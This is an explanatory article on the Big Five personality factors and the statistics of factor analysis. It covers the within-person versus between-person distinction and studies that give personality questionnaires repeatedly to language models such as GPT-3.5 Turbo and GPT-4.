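# The Big Five personality structure within language models and across populations of them

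## The Big Five, personality questionnaires and factor analysis

The Big Five are five broad personality dimensions on which people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived them from ratings rather than from a theory of the mind. They collected the words people use to describe one another, had many people rate themselves or their acquaintances on those words, and looked at which ratings rose and fell together. People rated as talkative also tend to be rated as assertive and energetic, and seldom as shy, and this cluster is called extraversion. Agreeableness covers kindness and trust, conscientiousness covers order and reliability, neuroticism covers tension and worry, and openness covers imagination and wide interests. Researchers now also give Big Five questionnaires to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts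 of text to predict the next word. Whether a model's answers fall into the same five groups is a separate question from whether the model comes across as friendly or anxious, and answering it requires some knowledge of how the groups emerged in people.

### From the dictionary to five factors

The Big Five grew out of the lexical hypothesis, the conjecture that ordinary language comes to have words for the differences between people that matter most in social life. Francis Galton consulted a dictionary on this basis in 1884, according to Goldberg's first-hand history of the field, *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed almost 18,000 terms from an unabridged English dictionary that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell reduced some 4,500 of these to 35 variables, largely because factoring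 a larger set was impractical at the time, according to *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008).

Cattell believed that these variables reflected about a dozen factors, but others could not reproduce them. Donald Fiske found five in 1949, and Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five again in 1961 when they reanalysed data from eight samples. The psychologist John Digman believed for years that there were at least ten. In 1978, while preparing a course, he rechecked the correlations from several classic studies and found clerical errors in two of Cattell's. The factors matched across studies when he extracted five from each, but not when he extracted six or more. Agreement between independent samples has been the main argument for five factors ever since.

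All this work still relied on Cattell's 35 variables, so Goldberg had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, scored the adjectives in groups of similar meaning, and found the same five factors. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, describe the tradition as three steps: choose a subset of words, collect ratings on them from a large sample, and reduce the correlations to a few dimensions. The choice of words in the first step can change the structure found in the last.

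John and colleagues judge that the Big Five replicate well among speakers of Germanic languages, while the evidence from non-Western languages is more complicated. Openness is the weakest factor. It appears as intellect in German and as something closer to unconventionality in Dutch and Italian. Structures with only two or three factors are often more robust than the full five. A language model whose answers lacked an openness factor would therefore differ less strikingly from people than one whose answers lacked an extraversion factor.

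The five dimensions describe how people differ from one another. Goldberg stresses that they are a framework for organising hundreds of narrower traits, and that nobody meant to reduce a personality to five. A population of identical people would yield no factors, whatever those people were like, because there would be no differences to correlate. Whether the same dimensions also organise how a single person varies over time is a separate question. Psychologists disagree about what underlies the factors. Many researchers in the lexical tradition leave causes open, whereas Robert McCrae and Paul Costa regard the five as causal dispositions with a biological basis.

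### The questionnaires

Most personality studies of language models use one of four questionnaires. Each consists of short statements, called items, which the respondent rates from 1 to 5 for agreement or accuracy. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. Researchers subtract the answer to each reverse-keyed item from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then average all the items for that trait.

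| Questionnaire | Items | Trait in the example | Forward-keyed item | Reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 44 | Extraversion | "Is talkative" | "Tends to be quiet" |
| BFI-2 | 60 | Conscientiousness | "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" | "Sometimes behaves irresponsibly" |
| IPIP-50 | 50 | Extraversion | "Am the life of the party" | "Don't talk a lot" |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | 300 | Extraversion | "Love large parties" | "Avoid crowds" |

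The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) dates from 1991. Its openness scale has eight forward-keyed items and only two reverse-keyed ones. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John corrected such imbalances by giving every trait twelve items, half of them reverse-keyed. They also renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness". The other two questionnaires come from the International Personality Item Pool, a free public collection. The IPIP-50 measures emotional stability, the opposite pole of neuroticism, so its scores on that scale must be reversed before they are compared with neuroticism scores from other studies. The IPIP-NEO-300 divides each trait into six facets, or narrower traits, with ten items each.

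*Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) explains how Goldberg chose the items for the IPIP-NEO-300. He began with 1,252 candidates and picked those that correlated best with the facets of an older commercial inventory. He dropped near-duplicates and then replaced items that lowered a scale's internal consistency. The makers of the BFI-44 chose their final items by factor analysis in large samples of students. Both questionnaires therefore contain items selected partly because people's answers to them correlate with one another, and no one has made a comparable selection using language models' answers.

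The instructions on IPIP's sample form for the 50 items have respondents describe themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. It is not obvious who those people would be for a language model.

### Factor analysis, step by step

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many items by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. John and colleagues report a study in which ten psychologists described each of 280 people using adjectives. The study's numbers for four of these adjectives (talkative, quiet, organized and careless) can serve as a small example.

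The analysis starts from a table of ratings with one row per respondent and one column per item, here 280 rows and four columns. The analyst then correlates each pair of columns, which gives six correlations for four items. A correlation near 1 means that people who score high on one item also score high on the other, a correlation near −1 means that people who score high on one score low on the other, and 0 means no linear relation.

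The third step looks for factors that could have produced those correlations. With ratings in standard units (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and two uncorrelated factors, the model for item *i* is

rating*ᵢ* = *aᵢ*F₁ + *bᵢ*F₂ + *eᵢ*

where F₁ and F₂ are a person's positions on the two factors, *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the item's loadings, and *eᵢ* is whatever is peculiar to that item. The correlation between two items *i* and *j* should then equal *aᵢaⱼ* + *bᵢbⱼ*. John and colleagues print each adjective's loading on its own factor only; setting the others to zero, as a simplification, gives this:

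| | Talkative | Quiet | Organized | Careless | Loading on F₁ | Loading on F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 1 | −.71 | 0 | 0 | .85 | 0 |
| Quiet | −.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −.83 | 0 |
| Organized | 0 | 0 | 1 | −.46 | 0 | .80 |
| Careless | 0 | 0 | −.46 | 1 | 0 | −.58 |

The correlation of −.71 is the product of the loadings .85 and −.83, and the −.46 is the product of .80 and −.58. The six correlations reduce to two factors, which a reader would name extraversion and conscientiousness after judging what the items that load together share. In practice two items per factor are too few, since loadings of .90 and −.79 would reproduce the −.71 just as well. Analysts also have to choose among equally good solutions, which they do by rotating the factors until each item loads, as far as possible, on one of them.

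The analyst must also decide how many factors to keep. The usual guide is the list of eigenvalues, which show how much of the items' total variance each successive dimension accounts for. In the example they are 1.71, 1.46, .54 and .29, adding up to 4, the number of items. Only the first two dimensions account for more variance than a single item does, so the analyst keeps two. Analysts often look for a sharp drop instead. When Soto and John analysed the 15 facet scales of the BFI-2 in 1,000 adults, using the closely related method of principal components, the eigenvalues declined gradually from 4.05 for the first component to 1.32 for the fifth, then dropped to 0.56 for the sixth. The first five components account for about 74 per cent of the variance. When they analysed the 60 individual items instead, a sixth component also appeared, which reflected a response bias caused by some people's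 habit of agreeing with items regardless of content.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

The procedure so far is exploratory because every item may load on every factor, and the researcher estimates the pattern of loadings from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor, then uses fit indices to test how well that model reproduces the observed correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items correlate, with 1 as the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit relative to the model's complexity. Its best value is 0, and researchers commonly accept values up to about .06 or .08.

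Human data do not pass such tests easily. When Soto and John fitted a single factor to the twelve items of each BFI-2 trait in the same 1,000 adults, the CFI was no higher than .805 for any trait, which they count as poor. It reached .930 or more for all five traits only after they allowed for three facets within each trait and for people's tendency to agree with statements. A poor CFI for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without the human result for the same items and specification.

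Tucker's phi, or factor congruence, measures how alike two sets of loadings are. For loadings *xᵢ* from one sample and *yᵢ* from another,

φ = Σ*xᵢyᵢ* / √(Σ*xᵢ*² · Σ*yᵢ*²)

and a value of 1 means that the loadings are proportional. The BFI-2 items gave .97 or higher for every factor when Soto and John compared the 1,000 adults, recruited online, with a sample of students. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* lists proposed cut-offs for similarity anywhere from .80 to .95 and calls them mostly rules of thumb, so it is better to look at the number itself than at the verdict "replicated".

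Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, the degree to which the items of one scale go together. If *k* items have an average correlation *r* after reverse-scoring, the standardised version is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

An average correlation of .30 between items gives an alpha of .63 with four items and .84 with twelve, so a long scale can have a high alpha even if its items correlate only modestly. In human samples from the United States and Canada, the BFI-44 scales have alphas between .75 and .90. But a high alpha does not show that a questionnaire measures five separate traits. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that a tendency to give socially desirable answers can inflate alpha while the items all load on one general factor.

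### Trait level and trait structure

A trait level is a respondent's score on one trait, while trait structure is the pattern of correlations between items across respondents. The two are largely independent mathematically. For example, adding one point to everyone's answer on an item (ignoring the ends of the scale) raises the item's average but doesn't change any correlations.

A model can score high on agreeableness even if its answers contain no agreeableness factor. Suppose it takes a questionnaire a hundred times and each time answers 5 to every forward-keyed agreeableness item and 1 to every reverse-keyed one. It gets the highest possible score, but there is no factor because answers that never vary cannot correlate with one another. A less extreme model might average 4.3 and vary from run to run, but in ways unrelated to which items concern agreeableness. Serapio-García, Safdari and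 colleagues (2023) also note in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* that a model may show elevated agreeableness although its answers form no consistent pattern across the questionnaire. Reports that a chatbot is "highly agreeable" nearly always describe its average score, and no number of them would show that it has the human trait structure.

### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

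A model receives an item as part of a prompt, the text to which it responds. In the procedure of Serapio-García and colleagues, the prompt opens with a short self-description and an instruction to rate a statement, followed by the item and the list of permitted answers. The researchers computed the probability of each permitted answer as a continuation of the prompt and took the most probable as the response, rather than letting the model write freely.

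They also put each item in a fresh context, so that earlier items and answers could not influence later ones. Other researchers present all the items in one conversation, which is closer to how a person fills in a form but lets the model match its later answers to its earlier ones. Correlations between items can then reflect this matching.

Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the model gives its most probable answer every time, so a hundred runs of the same prompt yield identical or nearly identical rows, with almost no variation for factor analysis. The kind of model matters too. A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to act as an assistant. Among the 18 models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested, the evidence for reliable measurement was stronger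 for the larger and the instruction-tuned ones.

According to IPIP, item order and the number of response options generally make little difference for human respondents. It isn't safe to assume the same for language models. Lin describes a case in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences.

The biggest choice is what each row of the table represents. If the rows are repeated runs or contexts of one model answering as itself, factor analysis gives within-model structure. If each row is a different model, it gives between-model structure. A researcher can also give one model persona prompts, which tell it to answer as a described person. If each row is one of these imagined people, factor analysis gives simulated-respondent structure. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, but the variation comes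 from different sources, so finding five factors in one kind of table does not imply that they exist in another.

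## Why structure between respondents need not exist within any of them

Two questionnaire items can correlate because some respondents score higher than others on both, or because the same respondent scores higher on both on some occasions than on others. Neither pattern implies the other. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, yet each typist makes more mistakes when going faster than usual. Comparing typists only with one another would wrongly suggest that a typist could make fewer mistakes by speeding up. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) take this example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*.

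### Splitting the covariance

Covariance measures how far two items rise and fall together, in the items' own units. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Let *xᵢₜ* and *yᵢₜ* be respondent *i*'s answers to two items on occasion *t*, with *T* occasions for everyone. An answer's distance from the overall mean has two parts: the distance from the respondent's own mean, and the distance of that mean from the overall one. Multiplying these out for both items and adding up all the rows gives

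Σ*ᵢₜ*(*xᵢₜ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢₜ* − *ȳ*) = *T* Σ*ᵢ*(*x̄ᵢ* − *x̄*)(*ȳᵢ* − *ȳ*) + Σ*ᵢₜ*(*xᵢₜ* − *x̄ᵢ*)(*yᵢₜ* − *ȳᵢ*)

The cross terms vanish because each respondent's deviations from their own mean sum to zero. The right side contains the between-respondent part and the within-respondent part, which can have opposite signs.

For example, three respondents might each answer two items on three occasions. Their mean answers are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and over the three occasions each respondent departs from their own mean by (+1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, +1).

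| Respondent | Mean | Occasion 1 | Occasion 2 | Occasion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| B | (3, 3) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, 4) |
| C | (4, 4) | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | (3, 5) |

The three means lie on a rising line, so the between-respondent correlation is +1. Each respondent's answers lie on a falling line, so the within-respondent correlation is −1. The between part of the sum is 3 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 6 and the within part is 3 × (−1 + 0 − 1) = −6. These cancel, so the correlation across all nine rows is 0. A researcher who pooled the rows would conclude that the items are unrelated, although they are perfectly correlated at both levels.

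The pooled figure depends on how much of the variance lies at each level. If a share ρ of each item's variance lies between respondents, then

*r*(pooled) = ρ *r*(between) + (1 − ρ) *r*(within)

Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation, and in the example it is .5. Halving every departure from the mean would raise ρ to .8 and the pooled correlation to .6, without changing the correlation at either level.

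An ordinary survey has only one row per person, so a researcher can't make this split. The survey's correlations mix lasting differences between people with each person's state that day. Personality questionnaires reduce the mixing by asking people how they are in general, but can't remove it.

Reversals like this also occur in real data. In *Elliptical Insights*, Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013) recount William Robinson's analysis of the 1930 United States census. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates (a correlation of .526), but among individuals the correlation between foreign birth and literacy was −.118. Immigrants tended to settle where literacy was already above average. Inferring individual relationships from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. The opposite inference, from individuals to groups, is called the atomistic fallacy,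 and it is just as tempting with language models. A pattern in repeated runs of one model doesn't establish how models differ from one another.

### Ergodicity

Results carry over between the two levels if the process is ergodic, a concept Peter Molenaar brought into psychology from thermodynamics. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give two requirements. The process must be stationary, meaning that its means, variances and covariances stay the same over time. It must also be homogeneous, meaning that these are the same for everyone in the population. If both hold, a survey of many people on one day and a long diary from a single person give the same statistics, and a factor analysis of either gives the same loadings.

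Homogeneity is a strict requirement. Hamaker and Schuurman imagine a diary study in which a drink lowers anxiety by the same amount in everyone, but people who drink more are also more anxious on average. Although the process is the same in each person, it is not ergodic because people's averages differ. Respondents A, B and C fail the homogeneity requirement for the same reason.

Strict ergodicity therefore rules out stable personality differences, since those are differences in people's averages. In a passage that Hamaker and Schuurman quote, Molenaar's *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) concluded that the psychometrics of the day was incomplete: "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual". But it is so easy to show that personality is not ergodic that doing so settles little about the Big Five. A more useful question is whether the pattern of covariances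 is the same within people as between them, even though their means differ. Only repeated measurements can answer it.

### Repeated measurements of people

People vary a great deal from one moment to the next. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (Fleeson, 2001) reports three studies in which participants repeatedly recorded their behaviour over two to three weeks. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait, but each person's average was almost perfectly stable, and so was the amount by which they varied. Fleeson therefore describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states. Extraverts have a higher average level of extraversion, but they are still quiet for some of the week.

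*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?* (2023) followed more than 900 people over six days and found that the share of variance between people ranged from .16 for extraversion to .26 for neuroticism and agreeableness. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) cites a range of .18 to .33. By the formula above, if that share is .25, two measures that correlate .40 between people and not at all within them would correlate only .10 across single moments.

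Variation within a person can be large without having five dimensions. To test whether it has them, Borkenau and Ostendorf (1998), in *The Big Five as states*, had 22 students rate themselves on 30 Big Five items every day for 90 days. For each student, they correlated the items across the 90 days, extracted factors, and rotated these towards the structure already known from differences between people. When they averaged the correlations over all 22 students before extracting factors, the factors matched that structure substantially, but the match was worse for individual students.

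Borkenau and Ostendorf conclude from their study that the Big Five are useful for describing how people vary over time, while critics of trait theory cite it as evidence that the structures within and between people differ. Rotating the factors towards a target gives them the best possible chance of matching it, which favours Borkenau and Ostendorf's conclusion. But a correlation computed from 90 days has a standard error of about .10 when the true value is near zero, so a single student's factors would look somewhat irregular even if every student had the same underlying structure. The averaged result is safer than the results for individual students, but it may not describe any particular student.

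*Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale*, a larger study, supports this. It analysed daily self-ratings on 20-item and 10-item scales from 1,041 people in three samples, and a five-factor structure fitted the data well both between and within people. So the Big Five do appear within people, at least on average, even though the statistical argument shows that they need not.

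Fisher and colleagues studied how far individuals depart from such averages, though in moods, symptoms and heart rate rather than the Big Five. They used the same observations from six existing datasets to compute correlations within each person over time and correlations between people, first across everyone's first observation, then across everyone's second, and so on. In one dataset, 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety or depressive disorder, answered questions four times a day for 30 days.

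| Pair of variables in this dataset | Average correlation within people (standard deviation) | Average correlation between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .47 (.23) | .75 (.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | .40 (.22) | .71 (.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | .23 (.23) | .46 (.11) |

Across all six datasets, the two averages agreed in four of nine comparisons and disagreed in five. The correlations varied two to four times as much between people as between group snapshots. Fisher and colleagues take this as a warning that group results are less precise than they look. The ratio is hard to interpret, though, because the group snapshots all contain the same people and so should resemble one another. The spread between people is more informative. With about 130 observations per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly .07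 around a correlation of .47, but the observed standard deviation was .23. It was still .22 after the researchers removed the dependence of each answer on earlier ones.

The correlation between two variables can even be positive in some people and negative in others. Among 83 people with personality disorders who filled in a daily survey, the correlation between positive and negative mood averaged .05 within people and was .01 between people. These values are close, but the within-person correlations had a standard deviation of .23. In some people the two moods rose together and in others one rose as the other fell, so the average of about zero described neither group.

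### Borsboom's argument about causes

These findings concern patterns of correlation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the usual evidence cannot show that a factor found between people causes anything inside a person. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain observed answers, and the factors in factor analysis are the best-known kind.

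1. The standard factor model describes answers that many people give at one time, and its factors account for differences between those people.
2. In that model a person's position on a factor is a constant.
3. A cause has to covary with its effect, whether in fact or in some counterfactual comparison, and a constant covaries with nothing.
4. "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" seems to supply the missing comparison. What supports the sentence, however, is that other, less intelligent people score lower, so it is a comparison between people in disguise.
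5. The sentence would be about Einstein himself if the ways in which he could differ from himself were the same as the ways in which he differs from others. The model neither assumes this nor tests it.
6. A well-fitting factor model can therefore support the claim that differences on the factor cause differences in answers between people, but not the claim that a person's position on it causes that person's answers.

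Height satisfies the fifth premise because it works the same way within and between people. A short man in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man. No one has shown this equivalence for intelligence or extraversion. Borsboom and colleagues call this assumption local homogeneity and cite a proof that it doesn't follow from the rest of the model. They also describe simulations by Molenaar and others in which each artificial person followed a different factor model, one with a single factor, another with two, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the between-person data excellently, even when most of the individuals had a different structure.

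The argument allows that a trait could be a cause. Borsboom and colleagues say that some other conception of intelligence might have a causal role within a person, but that a thousand successful replications of a between-person model would not establish such a role.

Borsboom and colleagues sort psychological constructs into three classes. A construct is *locally homogeneous* if its structure is the same within each person as between people, as may be true of arousal or mood. It is *locally heterogeneous* if its structure differs from person to person. It is *locally irrelevant* if it hardly varies within a person, so that repeated answers contain little except error and have no structure to find. They note that Borkenau and Ostendorf's diaries seem to contradict the expectation that the Big Five, as highly stable traits, would be locally irrelevant.

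### The reply from trait theorists

Many trait theorists hold that traits act inside people. McCrae and Costa, for instance, treat extraversion as a cause of going to parties. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) presents Weinberger's philosophical argument for this view and then responds to it. The argument starts from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which calling something a cause means saying what would happen if one intervened on it. Weinberger reasons that a variable cannot have effects in a whole population without having them in some smaller group within it, and ultimately in at least one individual. Anyone who believes that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores must then believe that changing John's intelligence would change his score.

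Borsboom answers that a position on a factor is relative, like a rank. John's score of 1 means only that about 84 per cent of the population lies below him. It could be lowered to 0 by changing John or by leaving him as he is and raising everyone else. The winner of the 2014 Tour de France would likewise have come second if he had ridden worse or if somebody else had ridden faster. As long as the test scores are relative too, changing the population counts as an intervention on the factor, and it requires no cause inside John.

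This keeps a purely between-person reading consistent but makes it less appealing. Borsboom admits he does not find the resulting interpretation "desirable, plausible, or sensible", and points out that research on the genes for intelligence or the neural basis of personality hardly makes sense under it. Weinberger is probably right about what most psychologists mean when they call a trait a cause, but the evidence they usually offer, a factor structure across people, is too weak to show that traits are causes in that sense.

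*Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) divides a trait into a descriptive part, the distribution of a person's states, and an explanatory part, the social and cognitive mechanisms that produce those states. This keeps the idea that traits have causes inside people, but researchers would have to identify those causes separately because a factor analysis alone does not reveal them.

### Estimating both levels at once

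Multilevel factor analysis fits one factor model to the differences between respondents and another to the variation within them. It treats each set of answers as a sum,

**y***ᵢₜ* = **μ** + **b***ᵢ* + **w***ᵢₜ*

where **μ** holds the overall item means, **b***ᵢ* is respondent *i*'s lasting departure from them, and **w***ᵢₜ* is the departure on one occasion. Since the two kinds of departure are uncorrelated by assumption, the covariance matrix of the answers splits into a between part and a within part, each with its own factor model:

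Σ(between) = Λ_B Φ_B Λ_B′ + Θ_B

Σ(within) = Λ_W Φ_W Λ_W′ + Θ_W

Here Λ contains the loadings, Φ the variances and covariances of the factors, and Θ the variance peculiar to each item.

To estimate the within part, the analyst subtracts each respondent's mean from their answers and pools what remains. Friendly and colleagues recommend using this pooled within-group matrix for factor analysis whenever group means differ substantially. Estimating the between part requires a correction, because a respondent's mean over *T* occasions still contains some occasion-to-occasion variation. The covariance matrix of the observed means therefore equals Σ(between) plus Σ(within)/*T*, and the software has to account for the second term. With few occasions, analyzing the means without this correction would mix within-respondent structure into the between-respondent result.

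The analyst can then compare the number of factors and the loadings at the two levels. Büchner, Ewert and colleagues (2024), in *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis*, did this for self-compassion. They used 4,052 reports from 213 people and found evidence for two factors at both levels. The comparison matters for self-compassion because the theory concerns changes within a person, while most of the debate about its factors had relied on differences between people.

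Two limits of the method also apply to language models. It usually estimates a single within-respondent structure for everyone, so a good fit describes an average and could hide individual differences like those Fisher and colleagues found. The sample size for the between-respondent part is the number of respondents, no matter how often each one answers, so running twenty models a thousand times each gives only twenty cases for studying how models differ.

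### What can vary in a language model

People's answers vary from person to person and from one occasion to another. A language model's answers have at least four sources of variation, and the researcher decides which of them to include in the data table.

| Source of variation | What differs from row to row | Structure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Only the random choice of words, with model and prompt fixed | Within-model |
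| Wording and context | The phrasing of the instructions, the order of the items, the preceding conversation | Within-model |
| The model itself | Which model answers | Between-model |
| The person it is told to play | The persona prompt | Simulated-respondent |

If each item goes into a fresh context and the prompt never changes, sampling noise is independent across items. The expected correlation between items is then zero, whatever the model's character, and a factor analysis of many such runs would find only chance patterns. Correlations can arise when all the items share one conversation, or when the context changes from run to run and shifts several answers together. The second case is closer to a person having a good or a bad day.

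Persona data are harder to classify because the table looks like a human survey, but every row comes from one model. Pooling personas from several models makes the problem worse. If 20 models each play 50 people and a researcher factors all 1,000 rows together, the result mixes differences between models with differences between characters, in proportions set by the study design. The nine rows of the worked example mixed two opposite correlations in the same way, which produced a correlation of zero.

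Borsboom and colleagues consider local homogeneity untestable in humans because it concerns how a person would answer over many independent repetitions, with a brainwashing in between to erase the memory of each. But a language model in a fresh context has no memory of previous runs, so researchers can repeat a test under the same conditions as often as they like and compare the structure within one model with the structure across models.

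Borsboom and colleagues note that to model variability within a subject, "there has to be variability". A model that gives the same answers on every run, in every context tried, has trait levels but no within-model structure. A hundred such models could still differ from one another, and their fixed answers might fall into five groups, one group, or none.

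## Giving one model the same test many times

The most direct test of within-model structure is to give one model the same questionnaire hundreds of times, without assigning it a persona, and run a factor analysis on the answers. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, all from OpenAI, and found no factors that resembled the human traits. These models are several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones. The evidence is also limited because repeated runs of one prompt produce very little of the variation that factor analysis needs.

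### Four hundred runs per model

Peereboom and colleagues used two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 measures six traits, a variation of the Big Five that adds honesty-humility, with ten items per trait. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items, each rated from 1 to 6, on four unpleasant traits, including "sadistic cruelty". This scale came out in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, so these two models could not have learned its items.

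A single prompt contained both questionnaires. For each run the researchers drew a temperature at random between 0 and 1, the only thing they deliberately varied. They collected 401 runs per model and gave the same questionnaires to 401 people from a representative British sample, then removed unusable answers. The table shows the results for the HEXACO-60.

| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
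|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable sets of answers | 365 | 399 | 387 | 401 |
| Confirmatory analysis with the intended six factors | CFI .75, RMSEA .07 | Impossible estimates (correlations above 1) | No solution | Not computable |
| Factors in the exploratory analysis | 7 | 5 | 7 | Not computable |
| Items grouped by trait? | Mostly | Hardly | In two small factors | Not computable |

The human answers did not fit the intended model well either, but in the exploratory analysis most items still grouped with others from the same trait. In GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so it reflected the direction of the wording more than the content. GPT-4's answers also produced two small factors of only related items, one from honesty-humility and one from emotionality. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in all 401 runs, which made factor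 analysis impossible. On the dark-trait questionnaire, the answers from both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed a standard check of whether the items share enough variance to form factors.

Mixing temperatures could have distorted the correlations. If a model gives answer *k* with probability *p*(*k*) at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*q*(*k*) = *p*(*k*)^(1/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* *p*(*j*)^(1/*T*)

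Pooling runs from different temperatures makes items correlate whatever they ask about. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 answers an item with 5, 4 and 3 with probabilities .6, .3 and .1. Its average answer is 4.50, which rises to 4.76 at a temperature of 0.5. The average for a mirror-image item, with most of its probability on 1, falls from 1.50 to 1.24. Across the pooled runs, items near the top of the scale therefore rise and fall together, while items near the bottom move in the opposite direction. To guard against this, Peereboom and colleagues collected another 401 runs per model at each of ten fixed temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0. They found no sensible factor structure in those runs either.

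### Average scores with no structure behind them

The average scores alone would have looked much more like a personality profile. All three models scored higher than the human sample on extraversion, agreeableness and openness. In people, honesty-humility correlated between −.33 and −.57 with the four dark traits. In GPT-4 these correlations were weaker, at −.22 to −.24, but still negative as expected, and a researcher who looked no further could have concluded that the questionnaires worked. In GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlations were positive, at .40 or .41. That model also scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, 1.68 against 1.15, which Peereboom and colleagues note could be read as a sign that it is unsafe.

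The standard deviations in their results point to something more mundane. On a scale from 1 to 6, the largest standard deviation compatible with a mean of 1.68 is

√((1.68 − 1)(6 − 1.68)) = 1.71

and it occurs only if every score is either 1 or 6. GPT-3.5 Turbo's standard deviation on sadistic cruelty was 1.66. Most of its runs must therefore have scored close to 1, while roughly one in seven scored close to 6. The other three dark traits had almost identical means, standard deviations and correlations with honesty-humility, so the same runs were probably high on all four. An occasional change in how the model used the response scale would explain this. An occasional run in which the model answered like a villain is a less likely explanation, because the high-scoring runs also tended to score higher on honesty-humility.

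GPT-4's sadistic cruelty scores, by contrast, hardly varied, with a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of .18 across 387 runs. Those numbers are possible only if one or two runs scored at least two points above the minimum and nearly all the others scored 1 or very close to it. The correlation between sadistic cruelty and honesty-humility therefore depends on a handful of runs. It was −.22, which did not differ significantly from the human −.33.

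### Too little variation, or the wrong kind

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that human questionnaires do not measure the same traits in these models, and that the models may not have such traits at all. The second conclusion depends on their treating a model as a population and each run as a new member drawn from it. If that is right, a model with human-like traits should show the human factors, so the absence of those factors is evidence against such traits. They acknowledge that a model might instead resemble one individual, whose traits would not vary enough between runs to estimate a structure. They reply that even then, the correlations between honesty-humility and the dark traits should agree with theory.

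That reply is not very convincing, because the theory describes differences between people, and the mistakes one person makes on a form need not follow the pattern of those differences. If only chance varies from run to run, even a model with a strong and steady character would show no factors.

Correlations between items are also unreliable when a model's answers barely vary. Suppose a model takes a test 400 times and, on each of two items, answers 4 in four runs and 5 in the rest. If the 4s fall in different runs for the two items, the correlation is −.01. If they coincide in one run, it is .24, and if they coincide in two, it is .49. A factor analysis of many such items would fit these coincidences, and more runs would help only by adding more 4s.

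Newer models also vary little under a fixed prompt. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports 20 repetitions of the Big Five Inventory for each of three OpenAI models. The table gives mean scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 (.12) | 4.68 (.25) | 4.69 (.17) | 3.98 (.66) |
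| Conscientiousness | 4.06 (.12) | 4.12 (.32) | 4.69 (.16) | 3.55 (.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 (.11) | 3.15 (.28) | 3.10 (.37) | 3.18 (.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 (.13) | 4.27 (.32) | 4.27 (.18) | 3.66 (.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 (.20) | 1.98 (.39) | 2.11 (.21) | 3.04 (.88) |

Changing the temperature, or the amount of reasoning for GPT-5, altered the variance but left the averages largely the same. However, the human column shows variation between people, while the model columns show variation within one model. A model's repeated tests should be compared with the same person retaking the test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* and found that models' scores fluctuated more than people's did. The two findings are compatible because a model's scores can vary less than scores across a population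 but more than one person's scores on a retest.

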